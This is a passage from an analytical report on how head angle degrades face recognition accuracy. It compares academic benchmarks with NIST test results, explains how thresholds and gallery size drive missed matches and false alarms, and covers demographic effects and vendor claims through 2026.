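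All five systems were stable while yaw and pitch both stayed within 20 degrees. Once positive pitch passed 30 degrees, their false non-match rates rose above 80%. In a straight-line fit to ArcFace's similarity scores, each degree of pitch lowered the score by about 0.011, compared with 0.006 to 0.009 for each degree of yaw. Pitch also had a larger effect than yaw in the other four systems.

However, "beyond 30 degrees" covers a narrow range of angles in this experiment, because the generator did not turn the heads as far as the settings specified. When yaw was set to 90 degrees, a separate program that estimates pose measured only 34 degrees on one side and 45 on the other. Among the published examples, the steepest measured pitch was 34 degrees in the positive direction and only 21 in the negative. If the program underestimates steep angles, the true pitch was greater and accuracy fell less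 suddenly than it appears. On the real photographs in UHDB31, VGG-Face still identified 96 to 99% of people at 30 degrees of pitch. Finding the right person among 77 is easier than passing a threshold that only 1% of strangers pass, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that the generated images also exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

These experiments don't show whether faces are harder to recognize when looking up or looking down. Ung and colleagues had more trouble with positive pitch, but don't state whether positive means up or down. Grimmer and colleagues don't state it in words either, and they expected that negative pitch would have been just as harmful if they could have generated more of it. In UHDB31, negative pitch was harder, possibly only because its makers used the opposite sign.

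In PIE, one camera hung above the frontal camera and another below it, so the two directions can be compared. FaceIt identified 94% of people from above and 93% from below, but both views were close to frontal. Some evidence for steeper angles comes from human vision. Ung and colleagues cite an experiment by Favelle and Palmisano (2018), in which 80 people recognised faces across viewpoints better after seeing a face tilted down than one tilted sharply up. If algorithms behave the same way, faces would be easier to recognise from a ceiling camera than from a camera below, because a level head looks bowed when seen from above.

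### CFP-FP and CPLFW

Many papers on turned faces report results on two tests that use pairs of photographs instead of a gallery. CFP-FP draws on the celebrity photographs that Sengupta and colleagues collected, 10 frontal and 4 profile for each of 500 people. It has 7,000 pairs, each with one frontal photograph and one profile. Mesec and Jović estimate that the two photographs in a pair differ by 69 degrees of yaw on average, compared with 28 degrees in LFW. CPLFW is a version of LFW with 6,000 pairs chosen for their differences in pose.

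For both tests, the score is the share of pairs that the algorithm correctly classifies as the same person or different people. A coin toss would score 50%. In a search, the mate has to outscore everyone else in the gallery. The plain ArcFace network that Mesec and Jović trained classified 97.9% of CFP-FP pairs correctly, but found only 70.0% of people in profile when searching a Multi-PIE gallery of just 137 people. Part of that gap arises because many of the CFP-FP profiles are not turned a full 90 degrees.

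*Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization* (Stanishev, Lu and Ebrahimi, 2025) reports accuracy of 98.67% on CFP-FP and 93.83% on CPLFW, the highest scores in its comparison of six methods for handling pose, all of which used 50-layer networks. Larger networks with more training data may do better. Even ordinary networks now do better on CFP-FP than the people tested in the original study by Sengupta and colleagues.

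CFP-FP no longer distinguishes good networks from one another. Stanishev and colleagues trained a plain ArcFace network, with nothing added to handle pose, and it scored 98.43%. Their full method scored 0.24 percentage points higher, a gain of about 17 pairs in 7,000. Mesec and Jović trained a plain network in almost the same way and it scored 97.9%, so the two plain networks differed by about twice the gain from the new method. CPLFW still distinguishes networks to some extent. The full method gained 1.08 points on it, while the two plain networks differed by only 0.09.

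### How the test conditions bias the results

The galleries in these experiments are tiny compared with those of the police, which makes rank-1 accuracy look better than it would be in use. Suppose that, for a given probe, a randomly chosen stranger has a probability p of scoring higher than the mate. In a gallery of N people, the probability that the mate comes first is then

(1 − p)^(N − 1).

If p were the same for every probe, the 70% accuracy that Mesec and Jović found with 137 people would imply a p of about 0.26%, and accuracy would fall to 7% with 1,000 people. In reality, some probes are easy and would still succeed in a much larger gallery, so accuracy would fall less. We can only conclude from the formula that accuracy with 1,000 similar people would be somewhere between 7% and 70%.

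Having few people also makes the percentages imprecise, but that error can go either way. In the 91% result from Ung and colleagues, the network found 61 of 67 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. But their use of 15 gallery photographs per person makes the task easier than a search with one passport picture. When they reduced the gallery to between two and nine photographs per person, accuracy over all poses was 78 to 82%, compared with about 90% in a similar test with 15.

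Studio lighting also raises the algorithms' measured accuracy. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel tested VGG-Face on frontal photographs of 38 people under increasingly oblique light. When the light came from more than 77 degrees from the camera's direction, VGG-Face identified only 14 to 18% of the images, a smaller share than it identified in profile on Color FERET. Gross and colleagues found that FaceIt handled lighting changes well in frontal views, but that lighting and pose together could reduce its accuracy considerably, a combined effect that experiments changing only the angle can't measure.

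Photographs taken on the same day also inflate measured accuracy, because hair, make-up and skin have had no time to change. In PIE and M2FPA the cameras worked simultaneously, so a probe and its mate can show the same instant. Gross and colleagues tested the effect of a delay on AR, a collection that photographed people twice, two weeks apart. FaceIt's accuracy was about 18% lower when the gallery and probe came from different sessions. VGG-Face lost 1 to 7 percentage points over the same interval in tests where people wore sunglasses or a scarf. Newer networks probably lose less, but a police photograph may be years old.

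In all of these searches, the person searched for was in the gallery. Rank-1 accuracy is therefore too optimistic as a forecast of how often the top result will be right when some people aren't in the gallery. If half of them weren't, an algorithm with perfect rank-1 accuracy would return the wrong person in half of its searches, unless a threshold rejected those results.

Other features of the experiments make the algorithms look worse. VGG-Face was trained on pictures of the whole head, but Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel cropped the Color FERET photographs to the face. In their test with the most oblique light, a wider crop raised VGG-Face's accuracy from 14% to 28%, so it might also have improved the profile results. The networks in the table are also published research models, and the commercial algorithms that NIST tests may handle profiles better.

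## Why can the nearest match be right and still be missed?

The ArcFace network that Mesec and Jović tested ranked the right person first for 99.5% of faces turned by 60 degrees. A watchlist system built on the same network could still miss many of those people, because it raises an alert only when the top score reaches a threshold. Turning the head lowers the score for the correct match, and that score can fall below the threshold while still being the highest in the gallery. Such a search counts as a success in rank-1 accuracy, but the watchlist operator gets no alert.

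### A worked example

Suppose a watchlist includes one frontal photograph of a woman, and the match threshold is 0.50. All the scores here are invented. She scores 0.78 against her own photograph when she faces the camera, and 0.42 when she turns her head 60 degrees. The best-scoring stranger reaches 0.31 in a gallery of 1,000 people and 0.45 in a gallery of a million.

| Probe | Gallery size | Mate's score | Best stranger's score | Nearest entry | Result at a threshold of 0.50 |
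|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.31 | Mate | Correct alert |
| Frontal | 1,000,000 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Mate | Correct alert |
| 60 degrees | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.31 | Mate | No alert |
| 60 degrees | 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Stranger | No alert |

In the small gallery, the turned probe is nearest to the right person by a clear margin of 0.11, but its score of 0.42 is below the threshold, so there is no alert. Rank-1 accuracy over the two searches of that gallery is 100%, although only one of them produces an alert. In the large gallery, a stranger is nearest to the turned probe, so the search also counts as a failure under rank-1 accuracy.

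Her score is the same in both galleries because it depends only on the two photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) explains that this holds for any system that simply compares the probe with each entry. A larger gallery changes the result by adding strangers, any of whom might score higher than the best-scoring stranger so far.

The system can't simply accept 0.42, even though it is well clear of 0.31, because the operator doesn't know whether the person in front of the camera is on the list. For some passers-by who aren't, the nearest entry will score above 0.42. Accepting those matches would raise false alarms, which cost the operator money and cause innocent people discomfort, as *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) points out. The threshold therefore has to suit the people who are not on the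 list.

Researchers call a search open-set when the gallery may not contain the person. Su, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-Set Biometrics* that their field has mostly studied searches where the gallery does contain the person. The difference matters even with good photographs. In its 2019 report on tests run in 2018, NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the correct person's photo often ranked first but scored too low to distinguish from a false match. The difference can also affect which algorithm is best. In the *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), an open-set face search contest, one system found 92% of the enrolled people at the most lenient setting, but two others beat it at the strictest.

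### Turned faces at a fixed threshold

Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, measured how often turned faces fail at a fixed threshold. At a German test centre, they photographed volunteers with 13 cameras and compared each frontal photograph with those from the same recording at 15 and 45 degrees. Their main commercial algorithm scored each pair from 0 to 1. At their chosen threshold of 0.755, it accepted every same-person pair of frontal photographs. It also accepted 24 of about 6.1 million different-person pairs, all 24 showing identical twins.

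At 15 degrees the algorithm rejected at most 0.2% of same-person pairs. At 45 degrees it rejected 1.0% and 1.3% when the camera was to one side, 7.3% when it was above the face and 17.1% when it was below. A view from below was therefore harder for this algorithm than one from above, as Favelle and Palmisano found for people. This difference favors ceiling cameras, which view faces from above.

Most of these rejections happened because the software could not produce an embedding. This accounted for 6.4 of the 7.3 percentage points from above and 11.5 of the 17.1 from below. Lowering the threshold can't recover those faces, because they have no score. The other rejections would probably be more common in practice, since each pair came from one studio session and differed only in the view.

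### How false alarms grow with the gallery

The false match rate (FMR) describes a single comparison, but a search makes many. Take a probe of someone who is not in a gallery of N people. The chance that one comparison reaches the threshold is FMR, so the chance that it stays below is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N stay below is (1 − FMR)^N. The search raises a false alarm in every other case, so

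FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

While N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is close to N × FMR, and doubling the gallery doubles the false alarm rate. With an FMR of one in a million:

| Gallery size | False alarm rate (FPIR) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million would be excellent at a passport gate, but with a gallery of a million it produces a false alarm for most people who are not enrolled. Reducing false alarms to 1% of those people requires an FMR of about one in 100 million. Grother and colleagues calculate that limiting false alarms to one in 400 searches of a gallery of 12 million requires an FMR of about one in 5 billion.

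To reach such rates, the operator has to raise the threshold, but the mates' scores don't change. Turned faces are among the first to be missed because their scores are already low. Some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery so the operator doesn't have to change the threshold. But if the adjustment lowers every score, it has the same effect on a turned face as a higher threshold.

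### Relatives, lookalikes and demographic clusters

The formula assumes that all comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match. But some pairs of people are far more alike than others, and the FMR is an average over all pairs.

To take an extreme invented case, suppose 99% of people never match a stranger, and each of the remaining 1% has a one in 10,000 chance of matching any given stranger. The average FMR is still one in a million. With a gallery of 1,000, the overall false alarm rate is about 0.1%, as the formula predicts, but all the false alarms fall on the 1%, who each have a nearly 10% chance of one per search. With a gallery of a million, those people trigger an alarm at almost every search and nobody else ever does, so the overall rate is 1%, not the 63% the formula predicts. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the false alarm rate for a crowd and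 greatly understate it for some people in it.

Identical twins are the clearest real case. Grother and colleagues added photographs of one twin to a gallery of 640,000 people and searched with photographs of the other. With a typical algorithm, the twin very often scored above even the threshold that allows only one false alarm in 1,000 searches. Fraternal twins of different sexes usually scored lower. Tests by Schulz and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold would not solve the problem. Frontal photographs of identical twins scored 0.964 on average when compared with each other. Photographs of the same person scored lower when one showed the face from 45 degrees above (0.939) or below (0.891). A threshold high enough to reject the typical twin would therefore also reject many of these views of the right person.

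Siblings, parents and children, and unrelated lookalikes cause the same problem to a lesser degree. So do people of the same sex or national origin, and they can make up a large part of a gallery. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, extended the formula to cover this. For a probe from group x and a gallery with N_x people from that group and N_y from another,

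FPIR(x) = 1 − (1 − FMR_xx)^(N_x) × (1 − FMR_xy)^(N_y),

where FMR_xx is the false match rate within group x and FMR_xy is the rate between the groups.

Drozdowski and colleagues tested the extended formula with ArcFace on photographs of about 13,000 people. The false match rate (FMR) among women was almost four times that among men, and the FMR between women and men was about a tenth of the rates within each sex. When men made up 90% of the gallery, they had more false alarms than women, despite their lower FMR. The formula somewhat overestimated the false alarm rates but closely predicted the ratio between the sexes. Clustering within each sex would produce such an overestimate, although they had removed twins from the data.

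The size of the clusters also depends on the camera. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight algorithms on computer-generated people. On passport photographs, the results differed very little between ethnic groups. On simulated security-camera images, the FMR for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was double or triple the average, while European faces produced hardly any false matches. Tests on real photographs confirmed that the algorithms favour European faces, but the gap varied with the image generator and the quality of the pictures. An operator therefore can't use an FMR measured on passport photographs in the formula for a street camera.

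### Keeping or lowering the threshold

When turned faces score low, the operator can leave the threshold unchanged. This needs no new data and adds no false alarms, but the system will miss people who turn away unless it also captures them facing the camera.

A fixed threshold can reject many correct matches when something lowers their scores. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 0.495 on good frontal photographs of Black men, at which the algorithm accepted about 99% or more of probes with a mate. At the same threshold, it accepted only 23 to 45% of them when the probes had moderate blur or low resolution, and under 2% when the face was reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The probes were all frontal, so these percentages don't measure the effect of viewing angle.

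Lowering the threshold for everyone recovers some of the misses. At a threshold of 0.40, the woman in the worked example triggers a correct alert in the small gallery. In the large gallery, the system also reports the stranger, who scores 0.45 and ranks above her. The lower threshold also applies to frontal faces, which didn't need it. If it raised the FMR from one in a million to one in 100,000, the false alarm rate for a gallery of 10,000 would rise from 1% to 9.5%.

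The number of false alarms an operator can handle depends partly on the staff available to check them. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough reviewers to check 10 cases an hour. The office could set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 2.4%, or 240 cases a day.

For very poor images, no threshold works well. Pangelinan and colleagues used the correct answers to find the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error at each level of image quality. This threshold fell from about 0.49 for good images to 0.32 for the worst. At 0.32, the algorithm accepted a match for 63 to 72% of probes when the person was in the gallery, but also for 28 to 38% when the person was not. When the gallery did contain the person, the accepted match was correct only 66 to 84% of the time.

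### A threshold for each range of angles

The operator could instead keep the threshold at 0.50 for faces within 45 degrees of frontal and lower it to 0.40 beyond that. Frontal faces would then cause no additional false alarms. Whether turned faces would cause more depends on how turning the head changes strangers' scores.

In the worked example, the best stranger scores the same against both probes. If that were true in general, using the lower threshold for turned faces would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. But if strangers' scores also fall when the face is turned, the lower threshold can keep the FMR the same. Pangelinan and colleagues saw signs of a similar fall with blur and low resolution. At their fixed threshold, the share of strangers accepted fell from a few in 1,000 to practically none.

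One way to choose the thresholds is to express each score relative to the scores of strangers under the same conditions:

s′ = (s − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average score of different-person pairs and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) uses this calculation so that one threshold suits several demographic groups, and it works the same way for ranges of angles. Suppose strangers average 0.05 at every angle, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for frontal probes and 0.07 at 60 degrees (also invented). A frontal score of 0.50 is then 5 standard deviations above the average. The equivalent score at 60 degrees is 0.05 + 5 × 0.07 = 0.40, so the system would accept the woman's 0.42. This assumes that the two sets of scores have the same shape far from the average, where relatives and lookalikes have the most influence.

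The operator also needs test data for each range of angles. Showing with 95% confidence that an FMR is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent comparisons without a false match. With three ranges of yaw and three of pitch, the operator would need nine such tests, one for each combination.

The system must then estimate the angle of every face correctly. If it estimates the woman's angle as 40 degrees instead of 60, it applies the threshold of 0.50 and misses her. If it estimates that a nearly frontal stranger is turned 50 degrees, it applies 0.40 and may raise a false alarm. The estimates are probably least reliable for strongly turned faces, because some of the landmarks are hidden. Pangelinan and colleagues consider thresholds that adapt to conditions infeasible, because an operator can't know in advance which combination of image quality, gallery and demographic group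 will occur. That objection is weaker for pose alone, because software can estimate pose from the probe. However, a turned face in a surveillance image is often blurred and badly lit too.

### Calibration without an angle estimate

A system can also calibrate each probe separately. Geradts compared every probe with 600 other faces and used the average and spread of its 100 highest scores as μ and σ. This reduced misses from 53% to 30% on simulated video. But on real surveillance images, it wrongly rated 4 to 7% of different-person pairs as more likely to show the same person, compared with 0.5% when the calculation used all 600 scores. Geradts concludes that each of these methods needs its own validation. A different calibration, based on the estimated quality of both images, also gave more reliable results on simulated video. Neither experiment isolated pose, so they don't show how much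 either method would help with turned faces.

In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) call it a widespread misconception that a threshold on ordinary comparison scores is a good way to handle people who are not in the gallery. They got better results by converting the scores into the probability that the face belongs to each enrolled person.

Pangelinan and colleagues ran each search with ten separately trained networks and accepted a match only if all ten ranked the same person first. On the worst images, this rule accepted a match for 28 to 46% of probes of people in the gallery, and at least 97% of those matches were correct. It accepted a match for only 2 to 3% of probes of people not in the gallery. On good images, however, all ten networks ranked the same wrong person first for 6 to 8% of the people not in the gallery, which is far too often for crowd surveillance.

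## What do the large government tests show?

Most of the experiments on viewing angle tested published research networks on fewer than a thousand people. NIST tests mainly commercial algorithms, on galleries of up to 12 million people. It doesn't release its photographs, so developers can't adapt their software to them, as Mesec and Jović suspect some researchers have done with Multi-PIE. The best commercial algorithms handle turned heads far better than the published networks do. But the gap between the best algorithm and a typical one is much wider for turned heads than for good frontal photographs.

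NIST runs each algorithm on stored photographs, exactly as the developer delivered it. Grother, Ngan and Watson call this technology testing in *NIST Symposium*. It is cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out the camera, which may reject a bad photograph, and the people who review the matches. NIST ran the tests as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until July 2023. It then split the programme in two, and the recognition tests became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

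### The 2017 Face Recognition Prize Challenge

In 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, offered $50,000 in prizes for recognising people who were not posing for the camera. Companies and universities submitted 16 entries, and Grother and colleagues tested them at NIST.

Part of the challenge measured the effect of head angle alone. Grother and colleagues built five galleries of 16,000, 48,000, 160,000, 320,000 and 691,282 people, with one frontal portrait per person. They searched these galleries using controlled photographs of heads at set angles of yaw or pitch. For both rotations, they recorded how often the correct person's portrait ranked first (rank-1 accuracy). For yaw, they also recorded how often that portrait scored above a high threshold, at which one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery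 raised a false alarm.

At rank 1, many algorithms were excellent on frontal photographs from the same day but much worse when the head was pitched 40 degrees up or down. All but a few of them failed on profiles. When the threshold was applied, accuracy began to fall at smaller yaw angles, because the scores for turned faces dropped below it.

Pitch affected rank-1 accuracy much more than gallery size did, even though the largest gallery had 43 times as many people as the smallest. NIST measured the effect of gallery size more closely in its 2019 report, using frontal police photographs. For some of the more accurate algorithms, the rank-1 miss rate grew roughly as N^0.06, where N is the number of people in the gallery, so doubling the gallery raised the miss rate by about 4%. The most accurate algorithm missed 0.26% of people in a gallery of 640,000 and 0.31% in one of 12 million. This suggests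 that most misses come from a few hard photographs that would fail in a gallery of almost any size. If the same is true of turned faces, the small galleries in academic tests exaggerate accuracy less than their size would suggest.

Alignment corrects roll when it is the only rotation, but combined rotations are harder. Grother and colleagues give the example of a person lying down, a view that earlier algorithms had great difficulty with.

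The largest prize, $25,000, was for finding people in video. The probes were faces cropped from footage of a travel concourse, and the gallery held 691,282 portraits. The threshold again allowed a false alarm in one in 1,000 searches for people who were not enrolled, or about 79 of 79,403. The winner, the Chinese company Yitu, missed 20.4% of the enrolled people.

Yitu would have lost if the prize had been judged on rank-1 accuracy, because an algorithm from the Russian company NTechLab ranked the correct person first more often at every gallery size. But too many of NTechLab's correct matches scored below the threshold. NTechLab won a separate $20,000 prize for comparing pairs of news photographs, in which head angles varied widely and some faces were in profile. Its algorithm rejected 22% of same-person pairs at a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Grother and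 colleagues say that such a rejection rate would be intolerable for access control.

### False matches between turned faces

Whether an operator can safely lower the threshold for turned faces depends on how strangers' scores change with the angle. The Prize Challenge measured this on the news photographs. A program estimated the yaw of each face. Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people when both faces were within 15 degrees of frontal. They used the same threshold for every other combination of angles.

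For many of the more accurate algorithms, the false match rate (FMR) hardly changed with yaw. For others, it fell when the two faces were at different angles. Grother and colleagues read the drop as a sign that these algorithms could not match across angles at all and gave low scores to everybody. For the remaining algorithms, the FMR rose, which they call unexpected and undesirable. If a phone used such an algorithm, a thief would have a better chance of unlocking it by looking away from the camera.

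An operator could lower the threshold for turned faces without causing more false alarms only if the algorithm's false match rate falls as faces turn further to the side. Even then, an algorithm that can't match faces across angles would find few additional correct matches. If the false match rate rises instead, the operator would have to raise the threshold for turned faces to avoid extra false alarms, which would cause even more misses.

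These entries date from 2017, so an operator would need to repeat the measurement on a current algorithm. The yaw estimates were also noisy. A watchlist needs a false match rate far below one in 1,000, and yaw may have a different effect at that level.

Tests on the same photographs confirm that the difference in angle between two pictures matters more than the angle of either one. Algorithms missed the fewest matches between pictures of the same person when both faces were frontal. They missed more when both faces were turned to the same yaw, and more still as the two angles moved apart.

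### Profiles against 1.6 million people

NIST's 2019 report included searches with about 200,000 profile photographs, which police had taken at 90 degrees to the frontal view. A few algorithms matched them to galleries of frontal photographs nearly as accurately as the best algorithms of about 2010 matched one frontal photograph to another. NIST described recognition across a 90-degree change of view as a long-sought milestone.

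Rates for individual algorithms in March 2023 come from Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, in which a company that takes part in the tests relays NIST's results. For each kind of probe, it gives its own miss rate and the lowest that any competitor achieved. One set of figures is for rank 1, and the other is for a threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. All the searches in this table used galleries of 1.6 million, and the figures are miss rates in per cent:

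| Probe | Gallery | Best, rank 1 | Best, with threshold | Neurotechnology, rank 1 | Neurotechnology, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal police photograph | Police | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Police webcam | Police | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.82 |
| 90-degree profile | Police | 5.17 | 5.89 | 5.81 | 16.00 |
| Border desk | Visa | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Traveller kiosk | Visa | 3.87 | 4.77 | 5.10 | 24.12 |

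The best algorithm at rank 1 missed about 65 times as many people in profile as from the front. It still ranked the right person first for 94.8% of profiles when searching a gallery of 1.6 million people. The ArcFace network that Mesec and Jović tested did so for 70.0% of profiles with a gallery of 137. The reason for the difference between the two is unknown, because developers do not tell NIST what photographs they train on. More profiles in the training data would be a natural explanation, since Kortylewski and colleagues nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy by adding them in their experiment with rendered heads.

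At rank 1, Neurotechnology's algorithm was almost as good on profiles as the best algorithm. When the correct match also had to score above the threshold, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 16.00% of profiles, nearly three times the best miss rate. In at least 10.2% of its profile searches, therefore, the correct match ranked first but scored too low. Adding the threshold raised the best miss rate by only 0.72 percentage points, so how often a turned head pushes the correct match's score below the threshold depends heavily on the algorithm.

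The profiles were easy in other respects. Police took them in the same session as a frontal photograph, with the same standardised equipment. If that frontal photograph was the one in the gallery, the person had not aged between the two pictures.

Evidence from after March 2023 is patchier and comes mostly from vendors. One example is *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk at a NIST conference by an employee of the developer ROC. Klare used NIST's tables to put rank-1 accuracy on profiles at about 95% for several algorithms. The best algorithm had already reached that level two years earlier, so the clearest change is that others had caught up.

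Paravision (2025), another developer, reports that its miss rate on profiles fell from 43.11% to 14.39% between two generations of its software. Like NIST, it prints the rates as proportions (0.4311 and 0.1439), which are easy to misread as percentages. Paravision doesn't say whether a threshold applied, but one probably did, because it says that its 0.22% miss rate for border photographs in the same list was among the five best in the world. At rank 1, Neurotechnology had already reached 0.14% in 2023 without being the best.

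Companies also choose what to compare themselves with. ROC (2025) announced that it had the second-lowest error rate on profiles, but it compared itself only with Western vendors. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its algorithm came first in most of NIST's search categories in August 2026, including every type of search with police photographs, but gives no miss rate for profiles. The best algorithms of late 2026 may well miss fewer than 5% of profiles at rank 1, but these announcements don't establish how many fewer.

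### Kiosks and bowed heads

In December 2020 NIST added photographs from the kiosks that registered travellers use at immigration. The camera sits above a touchscreen and takes the picture while the traveller reads the screen, without checking the pose. Neurotechnology describes most heads in the images as pitched down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, with mild yaw, so the view resembles that from a high wall camera.

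Grother and colleagues reported in 2021 that even the more accurate algorithms often missed over 20% of people in kiosk photographs. They blamed steep downward pitch and faces cut off by the edge of the picture. By March 2023 the best algorithm missed 3.87% at rank 1 and 4.77% with the threshold. Neurotechnology's miss rate rose from 5.10% to 24.12% with the threshold, a larger increase than on profiles.

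Pitch can't explain all of these misses. The camera cuts off tall people above the eyes, or at the nose or mouth, and sometimes catches only the top of a short person's face. Ceiling lights behind the traveller leave some faces too dark, and the pictures measure only 320 by 240 pixels. Most border-desk photographs are the same size as the kiosk pictures and were searched against the same type of gallery, and they also have strong background light. Their best rank-1 miss rate was 0.09%, about a fortieth of the kiosk rate, so image size and background light probably explain little of the difference. Pitch and cropping are therefore the most likely main causes, but NIST's results do not separate their effects.

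### One-to-one comparisons at 45 degrees or more

NIST also compares pairs of photographs, one from a visa application and one from a border desk. It reports a separate result for pairs that differ by at least 45 degrees of yaw. Visa photographs are nearly always frontal, so in most of these pairs the traveller must have turned away from the border camera.

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) relays the results as they stood on 19 October 2026, with the median of NIST's table, which lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers. It also gives the best rates from March 2023. The figures are false non-match rates (FNMR) in per cent:

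| Pairs compared | FMR | Best, March 2023 | Best, October 2026 | Neurotechnology, October 2026 | Median, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and border, all | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Visa and border, 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 3.85 |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | – | 3.34 | 3.78 | 13.17 |

A difference of 45 degrees or more in viewing angle now adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the share of travellers rejected by the best algorithms, and about three points for the median algorithm. The commercial algorithm that Schulz and colleagues tested falls between the two, rejecting about 1% of faces at 45 degrees to either side.

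The 0.24% rate is much lower than the roughly 5% of profiles that the best algorithms miss in a search, partly because a search compares each profile with photos of 1.6 million people. The angles probably differ too. Border officers point the webcam at cooperative travellers, few of whom are likely to stand in full profile, so many of the pairs may differ by little more than 45 degrees. NIST's results therefore fit the steep drop in accuracy near full profile in the academic tests.

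The 45-degree test may also understate the errors of a system that uses a single threshold for all angles. According to Neurotechnology, the two images in each pair of different people also differ by at least 45 degrees, which implies that the threshold is set specifically for turned faces. If an algorithm's FMR falls with yaw, its threshold in this test would be lower than the one an operator would use for frontal faces.

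### From 2010 to 2026

Accuracy on frontal photographs improved most between 2013 and 2018, as developers moved to deep networks. According to NIST's 2019 report, error rates in 2018 were about a hundredth of those in 2010. By 2018, at least 30 developers had algorithms that were more accurate than the best one from late 2013.

Errors on frontal photographs have since become so rare that there is little left to gain. In early 2023 the company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces against 12 million police photographs, a miss rate of 0.12%, as reported in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Two years later the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate in that category, 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

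In recent years, algorithms have improved much more on turned faces than on faces in general. Klare compared the ten best algorithms from the three years to April 2025 with the ten best older ones. The error rate had fallen more than threefold on pairs at least 45 degrees apart and by a factor of about 1.5 on visa and border pairs in general, but it was largely unchanged on police photographs. Klare suggests that some of the remaining errors on police photographs may come from twins or from mistakes in NIST's identity records.

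Kiosk photographs are also hard to recognise, but the error rate on them fell by a factor of only about 1.3 in the same comparison. Cropping may be the reason, because training can help a network recognise a face from the side but cannot restore a mouth or forehead that the camera cut off.

Algorithms have become much better at matching unposed faces in news photographs. In 2017 NTechLab's winning entry rejected 22% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in 1,000. By March 2023, according to results relayed by Neurotechnology, the best algorithm rejected 2.93% of such pairs from a similar collection at an FMR of one in 100,000. The error rate was less than a seventh as high, even though the FMR was a hundred times lower.

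In the 2019 report, eight leading algorithms searching with unposed photographs failed to rank the right person first for 3.3 to 8.8% of people. When a threshold limited false alarms to 1% of searches, they missed 30.6 to 38.1%. With frontal police photographs, the same algorithms missed 0.4 to 2.8% at that false alarm rate. The unposed photographs varied in sharpness and lighting as well as pose, so the angle accounts for only part of the gap.

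Grother, Ngan and Watson give examples of searches in a gallery with 12 million other people. One person's portrait ranked first, with a high score, when the search photo was at 55 degrees of pitch and again when it was in full profile. In another example, the correct portrait was not in the top 50. They chose these cases as illustrations, so these cases don't show how often such searches succeed.

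Comparisons over time have been less exact since summer 2025, when NIST closed its tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and bring in new photographs (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). The small improvements in the one-to-one table between March 2023 and October 2026 could therefore partly reflect the change in photographs. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) lists plans for the search test that include more profile views and comparisons of one profile with another.

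### What the spread means for a buyer

If 100,000 genuine travellers turned at least 45 degrees from the camera, the best algorithm would reject 240 of them at the October 2026 rates, and the median algorithm would reject 3,850, or 16 times as many. The median algorithm makes between five and six times as many errors as the best on visa and border pairs in general, and about twice as many on police photographs. A cheaper or more familiar product may therefore do almost as well as the best in a passport office but far worse where people look away from the camera.

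Factors other than pose also separate good algorithms from typical ones. When both photographs come from border desks, the best algorithm rejects 0.28% of same-person pairs and the median algorithm rejects 4.70%, a slightly larger ratio than at 45 degrees. These photographs combine moderate changes of pose with strong background light and partly cropped faces.

The median is also a poor guide to what agencies use. It gives every developer equal weight, whether the company supplies a national police force or has never sold a system, and it may include algorithms submitted years ago. Most buyers can probably do better than the median by choosing from the upper part of the table.

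However, they would need to look at the right column. Klare points out that NIST's one-to-one table sorts developers by their results on visa and border pairs by default, and that most people treat this as the overall ranking. Neurotechnology is close to the best on that measure, with 0.19% against 0.14%, but at 45 degrees it makes four times as many errors. Paravision's older software is a more extreme case, missing only 0.26% of people in searches with border photographs but 43.11% in searches with profiles. Its successor was barely better on the border photographs but missed a third as many profiles.

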